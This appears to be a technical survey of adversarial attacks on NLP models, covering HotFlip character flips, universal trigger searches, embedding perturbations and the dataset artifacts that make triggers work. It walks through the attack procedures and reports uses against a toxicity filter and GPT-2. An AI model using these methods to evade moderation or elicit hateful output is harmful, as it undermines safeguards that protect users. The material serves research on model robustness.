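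The main target in the HotFlip paper was a CharCNN-LSTM, a network that builds a vector for each word from its characters and passes these vectors to an LSTM. Trained on AG News, it misclassified 8.27% of the test items. The attacker used beam search with a width of 10 and could change at most 10% of the characters in an item, with no more than one change per word. A change could not produce a word from the model's vocabulary, which ruled out edits such as changing "good" to "god".

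The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave a wrong class a probability at or above a set threshold. The beam search succeeded on more than 90% of items even at a threshold of 0.9. A greedy search did worse, especially at high thresholds. The beam search changed just over 4% of the characters on average at a threshold of 0.5, and 5.28% at 0.9. About 30% of the successful attacks needed only one or two changes, and most of those changes were flips.

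In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier relabel an item about the 100th birthday of Soweto, a South African township, from World to Sci/Tech with 95% confidence. The classifier had given World only 57% before the attack, so the item was already close to the decision boundary.

This experiment had a random baseline, which the earlier attack by Papernot and colleagues lacked. The same number of random changes fooled the classifier on only 2.7% of items at the 0.5 threshold. A full beam search with random numbers in place of the gradient fooled it on 6.2%. The search alone therefore explains little of the success, and the gradient was essential for this classifier.

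One character may matter so much because changing it can move a word's vector inside the network a long way. Changes chosen by HotFlip moved vectors much further than random changes did, often towards unrelated words. After "local" became "loral", the nearest words were "moral" and "coral". After "talk" became "taln", they included "tall" and "tale". The researchers picked these examples because the original word was no longer among the five nearest, so they do not show how often that happens. A person who reads "loral" in a news story can recover "local" from the rest of the sentence.

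Random edits did far more damage to translation models. In the follow-up study, one random insertion per word reduced the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, to 4.85 for French-to-English translation. Insertions chosen with the gradient reduced it only slightly further, to 4.74. The gradient helped more when the attacker had a precise goal. Removing one chosen word from the translation took an average of 1.9 character changes with the gradient and 7.7 without it. An attack that only has to cause an error is therefore a poor test of the method if almost any edit causes one.

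HotFlip's character version works only on models that read characters. BERT and most later classifiers read words and pieces of words, so changing one letter can split a word into different tokens, and no single gradient entry represents the change. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Charmer, which attacks such models without gradients. Charmer tests a space at each position and keeps the 20 positions where this raises the loss most. It then tries every character at those positions and applies the best edit. Against BERT on AG News, it succeeded on 98.51% of items with an average of 3.68 edits, taking about nine seconds per item. Faster hardware and the short list of positions made it practical to measure the true loss.

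An attacker without access to a model's gradients can also use what HotFlip learns from attacking a different model. Gil and colleagues trained a network to imitate HotFlip's choices on their own toxicity classifier. The network predicts the next flip directly, which made its attacks 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip with a beam of 5 or 10. They used it to alter 136 toxic comments, then submitted them to Perspective, Google's toxicity scoring service, whose model is not public. Perspective no longer labelled 42% of them as toxic. In a separate check, people judged 87.6% of altered toxic comments to be toxic, against 89.8% of unaltered ones.

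### Human readers

For the AG News attack, Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to classify 600 items, half of them altered. The classifier had labelled all 600 correctly in their original form, but it mislabelled all 300 altered items. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered items.

At least three people labelled each item. At least one of them chose the right class for 98.3% of the originals and 98% of the altered items. The share of items that all three got right fell by 7.95 points, so the edits made some items harder, but this drop is small compared with the classifier's complete failure on the same texts. The test covers only the topic of a news item, which readers can often tell from a few words. It does not show that every detail was preserved, and nobody asked the workers whether they noticed the edits.

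### Training on flipped text

HotFlip was fast enough to create new adversarial examples throughout training. A full beam search for each training text would still have been slow, so the researchers used a one-shot attack, which computes the gradient once on the original text and makes the highest-scoring flips all at once. They set the number of flips to 20% of the characters. Training took four to five times as long as usual.

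They compared the result with ordinary training and with dropout, a standard technique that randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero during training. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% | 1.7% |
| With dropout | 7.81% | 93.59% | 5.9% |
| With HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% | 28.3% |

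Adversarial training cut the attack's success by almost 29 points and slightly lowered the error on clean text. The attacks that still worked needed more flips. According to the conference poster by Ebrahimi and colleagues, training on real altered texts protected the model better than training on the shifted embeddings of Miyato and colleagues.

The attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time because it used a stronger search at test time than the one used in training. In the one-shot attack, each derivative estimates the effect of a flip with the rest of the text unchanged, but the attack changes a fifth of the characters at once, so some flips may cancel out or duplicate each other. The beam search could change only half as many characters, but it computes a new gradient after every edit and follows ten partial solutions, so it can find edits that work well together.

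The 28.3% also applies only to this particular search, and a better one might fool the model on more items. A guarantee has to cover every possible edit. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents a classifier designed to provide such guarantees. It is guaranteed to classify 38.80% of AG News items correctly after any single character edit, and 13.93% after any two.

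### Why the method did poorly on words

The HotFlip score works for words without any change, but a word swap is much more likely to alter the meaning of a text. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on SST with two classes, against a convolutional network that misclassified 13.95% of the test sentences. They accepted a swap only if it met these conditions:

- The embeddings of the two words had a cosine similarity above a threshold. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction.
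- Both words were the same part of speech.
- The original was not a stop word such as "the" or "of", because replacing these usually breaks the grammar.
- The replacement was not another form of the same word.

Standard embeddings place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, so the researchers measured similarity with embeddings they had trained further on the sentiment task, which should move such pairs apart.

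Under these rules, HotFlip could create only 41 adversarial examples with one or two flips, a reported 2% of the correctly classified test sentences. For 32 of the 41, at least four of five crowd workers agreed that the sentiment had not changed. The swaps in the other nine may have altered the meaning despite the strict rules.

Several of the successful swaps replaced a positive word in a negative review with a stronger one. One reviewer called *Enigma* "a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse", and the attack changed "good" to "terrific". The sentence is still sarcastic, but the classifier apparently gave too much weight to the single word. Another swap, from "clever" to "deft", changed the prediction from 83% negative to 65% positive.

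The low success rate is due more to the rules on which swaps are allowed than to the gradient. The unrestricted attack in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* changed nearly a third of sentiment predictions with one token, although on a different model and without any check on meaning. In the HotFlip paper, lowering the similarity threshold produced more adversarial examples, but they were of poorer quality. TextAttack, a library that reproduces published attacks, includes word-level HotFlip with a similarity threshold of 0.8 and a limit of two changed words.

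Ebrahimi and colleagues found one edit that avoids much of the problem. A word-based classifier replaces any word outside its vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, so an attacker can hide a word from it by misspelling the word in a way people can still read. Doing this to one word per sentence fooled the network on 22.1% of the sentences it had classified correctly. Training with the same kind of edit reduced this to 9.2% and lowered the error on clean text from 13.95% to 13.57%. The meaning-preserving swaps were too rare to serve as an attack, but training on them lowered the error on clean text more, to 12.90%.

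## 2019: universal triggers that work on any input

HotFlip searches for a new edit for each text, so the attacker needs access to the model's gradients every time. A universal trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen prediction when added to any input. The attacker searches for it once and can then reuse or publish it. Once it is published, anyone who can send text to the model can use it without technical knowledge.

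The idea came from work on image classifiers. In 2017, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that one fixed pattern of slight pixel changes could mislead a classifier on most images. Two groups applied this to text in 2019. The first, which included Moosavi-Dezfooli, presented its attack at a signal-processing conference in May. Wallace and colleagues released theirs in August and presented it at a conference in Hong Kong that November. Their search is stronger, and later researchers have used it as the standard for comparison.

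### One phrase for a whole dataset

Wallace and colleagues look for the trigger t that solves

minimise E over x in D of [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

where x is a text from the dataset D, "t; x" is the trigger followed by the text, f is the model, ỹ is the label the attacker wants and L is the loss for that label. E stands for the average over the dataset. HotFlip's main attack raised the loss for the correct label of one text, while this one lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label over many texts at once. The original words all stay in place. The only budget is the length of the trigger, and a longer one does more damage but is easier to notice.

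A trigger is called universal because the same one is added to every input. It can fail on some texts even when its average loss is low.

### The search step by step

To turn positive film reviews negative with three words, the search runs as follows:

1. Start with "the the the" and put it in front of each review in a batch of positive reviews.
2. Run the model and compute the gradient of the loss for "negative" at each of the three trigger positions. Average it over the batch.
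3. For each position, take the dot product of the average gradient with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary. This is HotFlip's swap score with an averaged gradient, except that the lowest values are now the best, because the attacker wants the loss to fall. Keep the 20 best words.
4. Begin with the leftmost position. Put each of its 20 candidates into the trigger, run the model on the batch and keep the word with the lowest true loss. Then do the same at the next position.
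5. Take a new batch and repeat until the trigger stops changing.

One round takes 60 runs on the batch, plus the passes that compute the gradient. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, testing every word at every position would take 30,000 runs.

To illustrate the averaging with the toy classifier from the earlier sections, suppose the dataset contains two positive reviews, "a good film" and "a fine film", and the trigger is a single word, initially "a". This word adds the same amount to both coordinates, so it changes neither prediction. The loss for "negative" is 2.13 on the first review and 1.31 on the second, an average of 1.72. The gradients at the trigger are (1.76, −1.76) and (1.46, −1.46), which average to (1.61, −1.61).

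| Trigger word | Dot product with average gradient | True average loss |
|---|---|---|
| dull | −2.42 | 0.22 |
| a | 0 | 1.72 |
| film | 0 | 1.72 |
| fine | 0.81 | 2.58 |
| good | 1.61 | 3.54 |

The search picks "dull", and the classifier now labels both reviews negative, with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88. The estimated fall of 2.42 is again inaccurate, as the true fall is 1.50, but the order is right. The two gradients also point the same way here. If a word helped the attack on one review and hurt it on the other, the effects would partly cancel in the average, so the method favours words that push most of the dataset in the same direction.

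Putting "dull" in front of a positive review is hardly a fair attack, because the word itself expresses a negative opinion. Without it, the toy classifier has no trigger, since no other token has a negative score. A real vocabulary still has thousands of words after opinion words are excluded.

### What made the search work

Wallace and colleagues also tried projected gradient steps, the older approach of shifting the embedding and then rounding to the nearest word. This converged more slowly than the ranking, so they used the ranking in all their experiments. They don't explain why it was slower, but the rounding problems described earlier probably contributed. The ranking needs no rounding, and the test on the real model then corrects some of the ranking's mistakes.

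A later rerun, *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), compared several ways to find a trigger for SST. The figures are the share of reviews the classifier still got right.

| Method | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| Gradient ranking | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Random words, chosen by true loss | 11.3% | 20.3% |
| Obvious words chosen by hand | 37.8% | 47.2% |
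| Nearest word after a gradient step | 68.0% | 39.0% |

On positive reviews, the nearest-word method did worse than even "bad bad bad", but random search came within three points of the gradient method. Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed sentiment words, so the vocabulary contained many strong triggers, and random search could soon find some by drawing words and keeping the most damaging ones. The gradient method's best trigger was "sucks lifeless lifeless", and random search's was "pointless sooooo lifeless". The gradient method had a clearer lead on negative reviews. The paper does not give the number of random words tested, which makes the comparison less informative.

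On SNLI, all three searches found a one-word trigger that cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to below 1% by making the model predict contradiction. A target this easy is therefore a poor test of which search is better, much as HotFlip's gradient added little when the aim was only to spoil a translation.

In the original experiments, testing more of the top-ranked candidate words with the real loss greatly improved a five-word trigger's attack on a sentiment classifier. Beam search helped little or not at all for classifiers, but it helped considerably for reading comprehension, perhaps because those triggers are longer and their words have to work together. Wallace and colleagues kept five partial triggers for reading comprehension but only one for word-level sentiment and for SNLI, where they tested 40 candidates instead of 20. They chose these values because their hardware was limited,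 and they expected larger ones to do better.

Starting the search from the word closest to the average of all embeddings, or from random words, gave similar results to starting from "the". The random restarts ended with similar losses, which suggests that each model has many triggers of about the same strength.

### Characters and pieces of words

The ranking needs a fixed list of embeddings, and some models have none for whole words. ELMo, a pretrained model that many classifiers of the time used as their first layer, gives a word a different vector in each sentence. But it builds these vectors from character embeddings, which don't depend on the sentence. Wallace and colleagues therefore searched for one invented four-character word, starting from "aaaa". They allowed only ordinary printable characters, such as letters and punctuation, so that the search could not insert the special codes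 that mark where a word begins or ends.

Some models read pieces of words, and they will split the finished text differently from the way the attacker built it if a swap puts two pieces side by side that together spell a longer piece in the vocabulary. After each swap, the program therefore turned the trigger back into ordinary text and split it again. This rarely disturbed the search because a trigger had only three to six pieces.

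### Film reviews without sentiment words

For the main sentiment experiment, Wallace and colleagues barred triggers from using any word on a published list of positive and negative terms. They attacked a bidirectional LSTM, which reads text in both directions. It had been trained on the two-class version of SST. They searched for triggers on the development set, which is data set aside for tuning, and measured their effect on the test set.

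| Goal | Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative, three words | zoning tapping fiennes | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Negative to positive, three words | comedy comedy blutarsky | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| Positive to negative, ELMo, four characters | u^{b | 89.1% | 51.5% |
| Negative to positive, ELMo, four characters | m&s~ | 90.1% | 52.2% |

Each accuracy is measured only on reviews of the class under attack. For positive reviews, a single word lowered accuracy to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%. The first word caused most of the drop, and each further word added less.

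None of the three words in "zoning tapping fiennes" expresses an opinion, and a person who reads them before a glowing review would still call the review positive. The second trigger is a little less neutral because it contains "comedy", which names a genre but may appear more often in praise. "Comedy" is not on the list of barred words. The list removes the most obvious opinion words but doesn't guarantee that the remaining words are neutral.

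Both word triggers are gibberish, so a person can easily spot them. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) searched for triggers that read more like English phrases.

The experiment has no control with random words, so it doesn't show directly how much of the fall comes from putting any three odd words in front of a review. In the rival attack on news items, described below, five random words reduced accuracy by about 5%. Random words probably had little effect on this sentiment model too, but that is a guess based on another dataset.

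### One word in front of a hypothesis

The SNLI attack adds one word to the start of the second sentence, the hypothesis, and leaves the first sentence, the premise, unchanged. Wallace and colleagues searched for words using the averaged gradients of two models: ESIM, which encodes both sentences with LSTMs, and the decomposable attention model (DA), which matches words between the two sentences without using word order. They then tested the resulting words on a third model, DA with ELMo embeddings, which they had not used in the search.

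They list the five strongest words for each correct label. The last three columns give the average drop in accuracy over those five words, in percentage points.

| Correct label | Examples of triggers | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody, sad, championship | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Neutral | nobody, sleeps, nothing | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Contradiction | joyously, talented, inspiring | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

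On entailment pairs, the word "nobody" reduced DA's accuracy from 89.46% to 0.15%, and the model labelled 99.43% of the pairs as contradictions. With "championship", DA instead labelled 98.4% of the entailment pairs as neutral.

The triggers were far less effective on contradictions. Even with "impress", the best of the five words against DA, the model still labelled 63.79% of them correctly and nearly all the rest neutral. The way paid workers wrote the SNLI sentences explains much of this imbalance.

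Adding "nobody" may also change the correct label. Putting it in front of the hypothesis "a man is outside" makes the sentence ungrammatical, but a reader who takes the word as a negation could reasonably answer "contradiction". *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports the same problem in a trigger search on a fact-checking model. The strongest one-word triggers were often "not", "neither" or "nowhere", which reverse a claim and so make the supposedly wrong verdict correct. The work addresses this by adding a second objective to the search, which favours words that keep the meaning.

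Negation cannot explain the whole SNLI result, though. "Sad", "scared" and "championship" are not negations, yet each left all three models with less than 2% accuracy on entailment pairs. Adding "sad" to a hypothesis could make it say more than the premise supports, so "neutral" might be a fair answer for some pairs. "Championship" is harder to explain this way because it has no clear effect on the meaning of an arbitrary sentence.

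### Transfer to the ELMo model

On entailment and contradiction pairs, the DA model with ELMo lost more accuracy than either of the models that supplied the gradients. On neutral pairs, ESIM lost by far the most. An attacker could therefore have found these words using two models of their own and used them against the third without seeing its parameters.

The test is limited because the third model had the same training data as the other two and the same design as one of them, with only its embeddings changed. It shows that the triggers don't depend on one particular set of embeddings. The test didn't cover models trained on other sentence pairs, and Wallace and colleagues left triggers that work across datasets to future work.

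Wallace et al. ran the same search on two tasks outside classification. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, they chose a false answer and searched for words to put around it. With "new york" as the answer to every "where" question, the trigger made the model give exactly that answer 46.7% of the time, compared with 16.9% for the two words alone. These triggers transferred less evenly to other models. The "new york" trigger worked on only 9.4% of questions in one model and 5.9% in another. The second task used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A nonsensical trigger of six word pieces made the smallest version of GPT-2 produce an explicitly racist statement in 63 of 100 samples, and a version about three times as large did so in 58.

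### A simpler search on news items

*Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, published by Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in May 2019, uses the projected steps that Wallace and colleagues later rejected. The attack starts with a trigger of random words. For each training text, it moves the embedding of every trigger word along the gradient, then picks the word whose embedding is closest in direction to the result. It does not shortlist candidate words or test them on the real model. The main version is untargeted, so it raises the loss for the correct label without aiming for a particular wrong class.

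Even this simple method worked well on AG News. The table shows the accuracy of three recurrent classifiers when the trigger is at the start of each item.

| Trigger words | LSTM | LSTM averaged over all words | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.42% | 92.80% | 93.23% |
| 1 | 49.72% | 87.92% | 89.07% |
| 3 | 25.35% | 25.23% | 28.53% |
| 5 | 25.84% | 25.00% | 25.01% |

The paper's abstract reports that a single word cut accuracy from 93% to 50%, but this holds only for the plain LSTM. One word lowered the other two models' accuracy by about four or five points, while three words severely reduced the accuracy of all three models.

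Accuracy stops falling at 25% because the model assigns nearly every item to one class, Sci/Tech. The four classes are equal in size, so a model that always predicts Sci/Tech is right a quarter of the time. An untargeted trigger that works by pushing items into one class cannot lower accuracy any further, so at 25% the attack has fully succeeded.

The position of the word also mattered. One word at the start cut the plain LSTM's accuracy to 49.72%, but one at the end cut it only to 88.72%, and one in the middle to 92%. For the bidirectional model, the end was slightly worse than the start. An attacker who can only append text, such as someone commenting below an article, might therefore need more words against some models.

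When Behjati and colleagues chose the target class in advance, Sci/Tech was again the easiest to target. A one-word trigger aimed at Sci/Tech lowered accuracy to 55.65%, while one aimed at Business lowered it only to 84.76%. They attribute this to technical words that rarely occur in other kinds of news. The Sci/Tech triggers support this explanation, since the single word was "abandonware" and the ten-word version included "astrobiology", "exobiology" and "tech".

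These words signal a news topic, much as "dull" signals a negative film review. Behjati and colleagues did not bar words that belong to the target class, so their triggers partly change what the text is about. One technical term would not turn a football report into a science story, but ten of them in front of a short item might at least make a reader hesitate. For this reason, and because the datasets differ, the fall to 25% is not comparable with the fall to 29.1% on film reviews.

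They also tried the attack on SST with all five classes and report that a one-word trigger lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 44.6%. An accuracy of 91.6% is implausibly high for an LSTM sorting unseen sentences into five classes, so it may have been measured partly on training data.

### One vector for every token

Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, objected that extra words are unlikely to preserve the grammar or meaning of the text. They added no words. Instead they looked for a single small vector δ and added it to the embedding of every token, whatever the token and whatever the text. The objective is

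maximise the average of L(x + δ) over the training texts, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss for the correct label and x + δ is the text with δ added to each of its embeddings. The method steps along the averaged gradient and, if the vector has become longer than ε, shortens it to that length. Since the vector never has to match a token, there is no rounding, and the problem is as smooth as it is for images.

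The target was BERT, trained separately for four tasks. With ε = 0.2, well below the average length of a token embedding, accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.9% to 58.5%, little better than guessing between two classes. When the task was to decide whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 49.9%. A random vector of the same length barely changed accuracy on either task, so the drop depends on the vector's direction. On the film-review task, about 84% of a token's five nearest neighbours stayed the same after the adversarial shift.

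Gao and Oates also trained a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary, with the same limit on length. This gives the attacker more freedom, because all the vectors could be equal to the single best one. Oddly, it did slightly worse on film reviews, at 60.8%, and had almost no effect on the question task, at 90.8%. The vectors for rare tokens probably got too few updates to reach a good direction, while the single vector was updated on every token in every text.

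Using only a tenth of the film-review training set, the attack reduced accuracy to 66.3% at ε = 0.15. Larger shares gave accuracies between 58.8% and 66.3%, with no steady trend.

Nobody can type such a vector, so Gao and Oates looked up the token nearest to each shifted embedding and replaced one token in the sentence. They list only a few examples, all from a task in which the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. In one, changing "the bears sniffed" to "a bears sniffed" switched the model's output to unacceptable, which was correct because the new sentence is ungrammatical. In another, changing "a book" to "the book" had the same effect, but the sentence was odd in either form. They give no success rate for texts, so the experiment shows a weakness of the network inside its embedding space, but not a practical way to attack it by changing the input text.

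### Triggers from the model alone

The search by Wallace and colleagues needs example texts as well as the model. An attacker may have only the model, for instance if a company publishes a classifier but keeps its training data private. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by using the model itself to produce the examples.

Singla and colleagues borrowed the idea of a "class impression" from image research. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes the image method, in which the attacker starts with a noisy image and adjusts it to make the classifier as confident as possible in one class. For text, Singla and colleagues started with a row of "the" and swapped tokens using the same gradient ranking until the model was very sure of the chosen class. Different lengths and starting words gave different impressions. They then ran the trigger search on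 these artificial texts, using 300 impressions in place of 900 real sentences for SST and 400 in place of 9,000 for SNLI.

An impression is a list of words more than a text. One for the positive class began "energizes energizes captivated", and a negative one began "spiritless ill-constructed ill-conceived". Those for SNLI made no obvious sense. The triggers were nevertheless about as strong as the ones from real data:

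| Class under attack | Before | Trigger from real data | Trigger from impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, positive | 93.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| SST, negative | 80.3% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| SNLI entailment, ESIM | 91% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| SNLI contradiction, ESIM | 79% | 64% | 66% |

The SNLI rows show the strongest listed word for each method. For entailment, both searches found "nobody", and accuracy on contradictions again stayed relatively high. The sentiment triggers from the word-based model also transferred to an ELMo model, lowering its accuracy from 86.2% to 32% on positive reviews and from 86.9% to 35% on negative ones.

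The 9.6% can't be fairly compared with the 29.1% for "zoning tapping fiennes", because the two attacks followed different rules in practice. Singla and colleagues say they removed sentiment words, but their triggers for positive reviews were "useless endurance useless" and, from real data, "worthless endurance useless". The two columns of their table can be fairly compared, since both allow such words, and this comparison supports the claim that real examples are not necessary for these models.

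The method was less effective against ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, used here to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Three-word triggers cut its accuracy from 95% to 45% on pairs with the same meaning and from 80.9% to 61.6% on pairs with different meanings.

Singla and colleagues give Google's sentiment service as an example of a public model with private training data. But their search requires gradients and that service returns only scores, so an attacker would have to build the trigger on another model and hope that it transfers. A search that uses only the returned probabilities avoids this problem. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) found that such a search works on a current commercial decision model, where adding one phrase per dataset changed the answer on 43% of unseen documents.

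## Why the triggers worked: dataset artifacts and simple heuristics

The three SNLI models fooled by the trigger word "nobody" were all trained on the same sentence pairs, so the cause might lie in the data. Wallace and colleagues checked this and found that most of their trigger words were dataset artifacts, words that predict a label because of how people wrote the dataset.

### How words came to predict labels

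About 2,500 workers wrote the SNLI hypotheses, and Bowman and colleagues gave them one example. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, it gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true sentence, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a possibly true one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified several shortcuts that workers seem to have used for each type of sentence. To write a true sentence, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a possible one, they added a purpose or a detail such as "sad" or "tall". For a false one, they used a negation or an activity such as sleeping, which conflicts with almost anything a person in a photo might be doing. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably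 because so many of the photos showed dogs. The worked example may have encouraged some of these habits, since it contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose.

A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. It scored 53.9% on the matched MNLI test set. The individual labels can still be right. "There are animals outdoors" does follow from the caption, but the word "animals" appears disproportionately often in true sentences.

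Collecting more data in the same way does not remove this kind of artifact. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simple model of two labels and a word that is equally common with both. Suppose writers discard a fraction r of the sentences that combine the word with the second label, and write new ones instead. Among sentences with the word, the share of the first label rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the share is two-thirds, however many sentences they write.

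### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

In an invented set of 30,000 hypotheses, 10,000 for each label, one word occurs in 300 hypotheses, of which 270 are contradictions. For this word and the contradiction label, p(word, label) is 0.009, p(word) is 0.01 and p(label) is 1/3. The ratio p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) is therefore 2.7, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, 0.99. A word unrelated to the label has a PMI of 0, and the maximum with three equally common labels is log 3, or 1.10.

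Any word that occurs only once reaches this maximum. To keep such words off the top of the list, Gururangan's and Wallace's groups added 100 to the count of each word with each label. If the other 30 hypotheses in the example are split evenly between entailment and neutral, the added counts lower the word's PMI to 0.62. The PMI of a word seen once falls below 0.01.

Wallace and colleagues ranked all the hypothesis words this way and looked up 30 triggers, ten for each target label.

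| Label the trigger produces | Triggers at or above the 95th percentile | Examples | Lowest-ranked trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 10 of 10 | nobody, sleeping, cats | none (97.11) |
| Neutral | 8 of 10 | winning, vacation, favorite | adoptive (27.23) |
| Entailment | 5 of 10 | least, near, objects | conspicuous (22.10) |

A word in a high percentile does not always have a strong link to a label. Gardner and colleagues count about 28,000 different words in SNLI, so the top 5% contains about 1,400 of them. Adding 100 to the counts also pushes the PMI of every rare word close to zero.

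In a more convincing reverse test, Wallace and colleagues put words with high PMI for contradiction in front of entailment hypotheses, without any gradient search. The accuracy of the DA model fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". "Nobody", the strongest contradiction trigger from the gradient search, lowered it to 0.15%. Someone with the training data but no access to the model could therefore have built an attack almost as strong. The result for "tv" also shows that a trigger does not have to be a negation.

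These words are uncommon, and none of the five with the highest PMI for contradiction occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradiction hypotheses. A rare word can still dominate a prediction if the training data contain few examples in which it is misleading. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction. A model trained on such data gets no examples of the phrase with a different label.

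### Why triggers rarely produce entailment

Triggers had much less effect on contradiction pairs. The five strongest words even lowered the share of these pairs that DA labelled as entailment, from 5.10% to between 0.03% and 2.87%.

Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models associate entailment with word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. A trigger is the same for every pair, so it cannot repeat the words of each premise. If five of a hypothesis's seven words occur in the premise, the overlap is 71%, and adding a trigger word that isn't in the premise lowers it to 62.5%.

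Word overlap between premise and hypothesis predicts entailment in SNLI and MNLI. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailment hypotheses in SNLI used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs with complete overlap in which the hypothesis followed from the premise, and 261 in which it did not.

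They then built a test set called HANS, in which word overlap is often misleading. In one misleading pair, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". After training on MNLI, ESIM and DA, the two architectures that Wallace's group used to find its triggers, got almost none of the misleading pairs right. BERT scored 0% on pairs that simply swapped the subject and the object.

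HANS probably makes the bias look larger than it is in ordinary text. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compared HANS with ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. When the correct answer was not entailment, RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, scored 56.2% on HANS and 93.6% on the MNLI pairs. Unfamiliar grammar may cause some of the errors on HANS, which uses constructions that are rare in MNLI.

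Wallace and colleagues did not test the overlap explanation directly, for example by copying words from each premise into its hypothesis. The imbalance also has a simpler explanation, which is that an extra word usually adds information to a sentence, so even a careful reader would switch from entailment to neutral more readily than from neutral to entailment.

### Answer types in SQuAD

SQuAD has no small set of labels, so Wallace and colleagues measured pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the question word and the four tokens on either side of the correct answer. "Because" had the highest PMI before answers to "why" questions, and the "why" trigger contains it. But the trigger also contains "how", which never occurred in the four tokens before those answers.

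They also built triggers from high-PMI words alone, making 20 random combinations for each question type and keeping the best. The table shows how often BiDAF, the model they used for the gradient search, gave exactly the answer the attacker wanted.

| Question | Attacker's answer alone | With high-PMI words around it | With the gradient trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
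| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |

The PMI words added little or nothing except on "who" questions. One reason may be that PMI ignores word order. Shuffling the words of the "why" trigger lowered its success from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%.

Another possible explanation is that BiDAF matches the type of answer to the question word, such as a person for "who" and a date for "when". When the researchers cut every question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. When they replaced "donald trump" with "jeff dean" in the "who" trigger, it still succeeded 40.8% of the time, as type matching would predict. Type matching explains the "why" results less well. "Bomb in the classroom" is not a reason, yet it worked on 44.5% of "why" questions, more often than the original answer, "to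 kill american people". The words around the answer probably mattered more than its type for these questions.

The near-perfect scores do not mean that BiDAF normally ignores the rest of the question. The shortened questions come from a test in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018), where BiDAF found the exact answer to 67.9% of full SQuAD questions but only 7.0% when it saw just the first word. A one-word question contains little that could favour another answer of the same type, so the trigger succeeds easily. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) adds that such inputs differ from anything in the training data, so a model may respond to them unusually.

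### From a working trigger to a learned shortcut

A trigger with high PMI shows that the word predicts the label in the data and that adding it changes the model's output. It is weaker evidence about how the model handles ordinary sentences. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took SNLI pairs that simple models could label, mostly by using cues in the hypothesis. They edited each premise by hand to change the correct label and kept the hypothesis the same. RoBERTa gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. It had learned to use the premise despite the artifacts. They did not test triggers on RoBERTa, and a model could pass this test but still fail when "nobody" is added to the start of the hypothesis.

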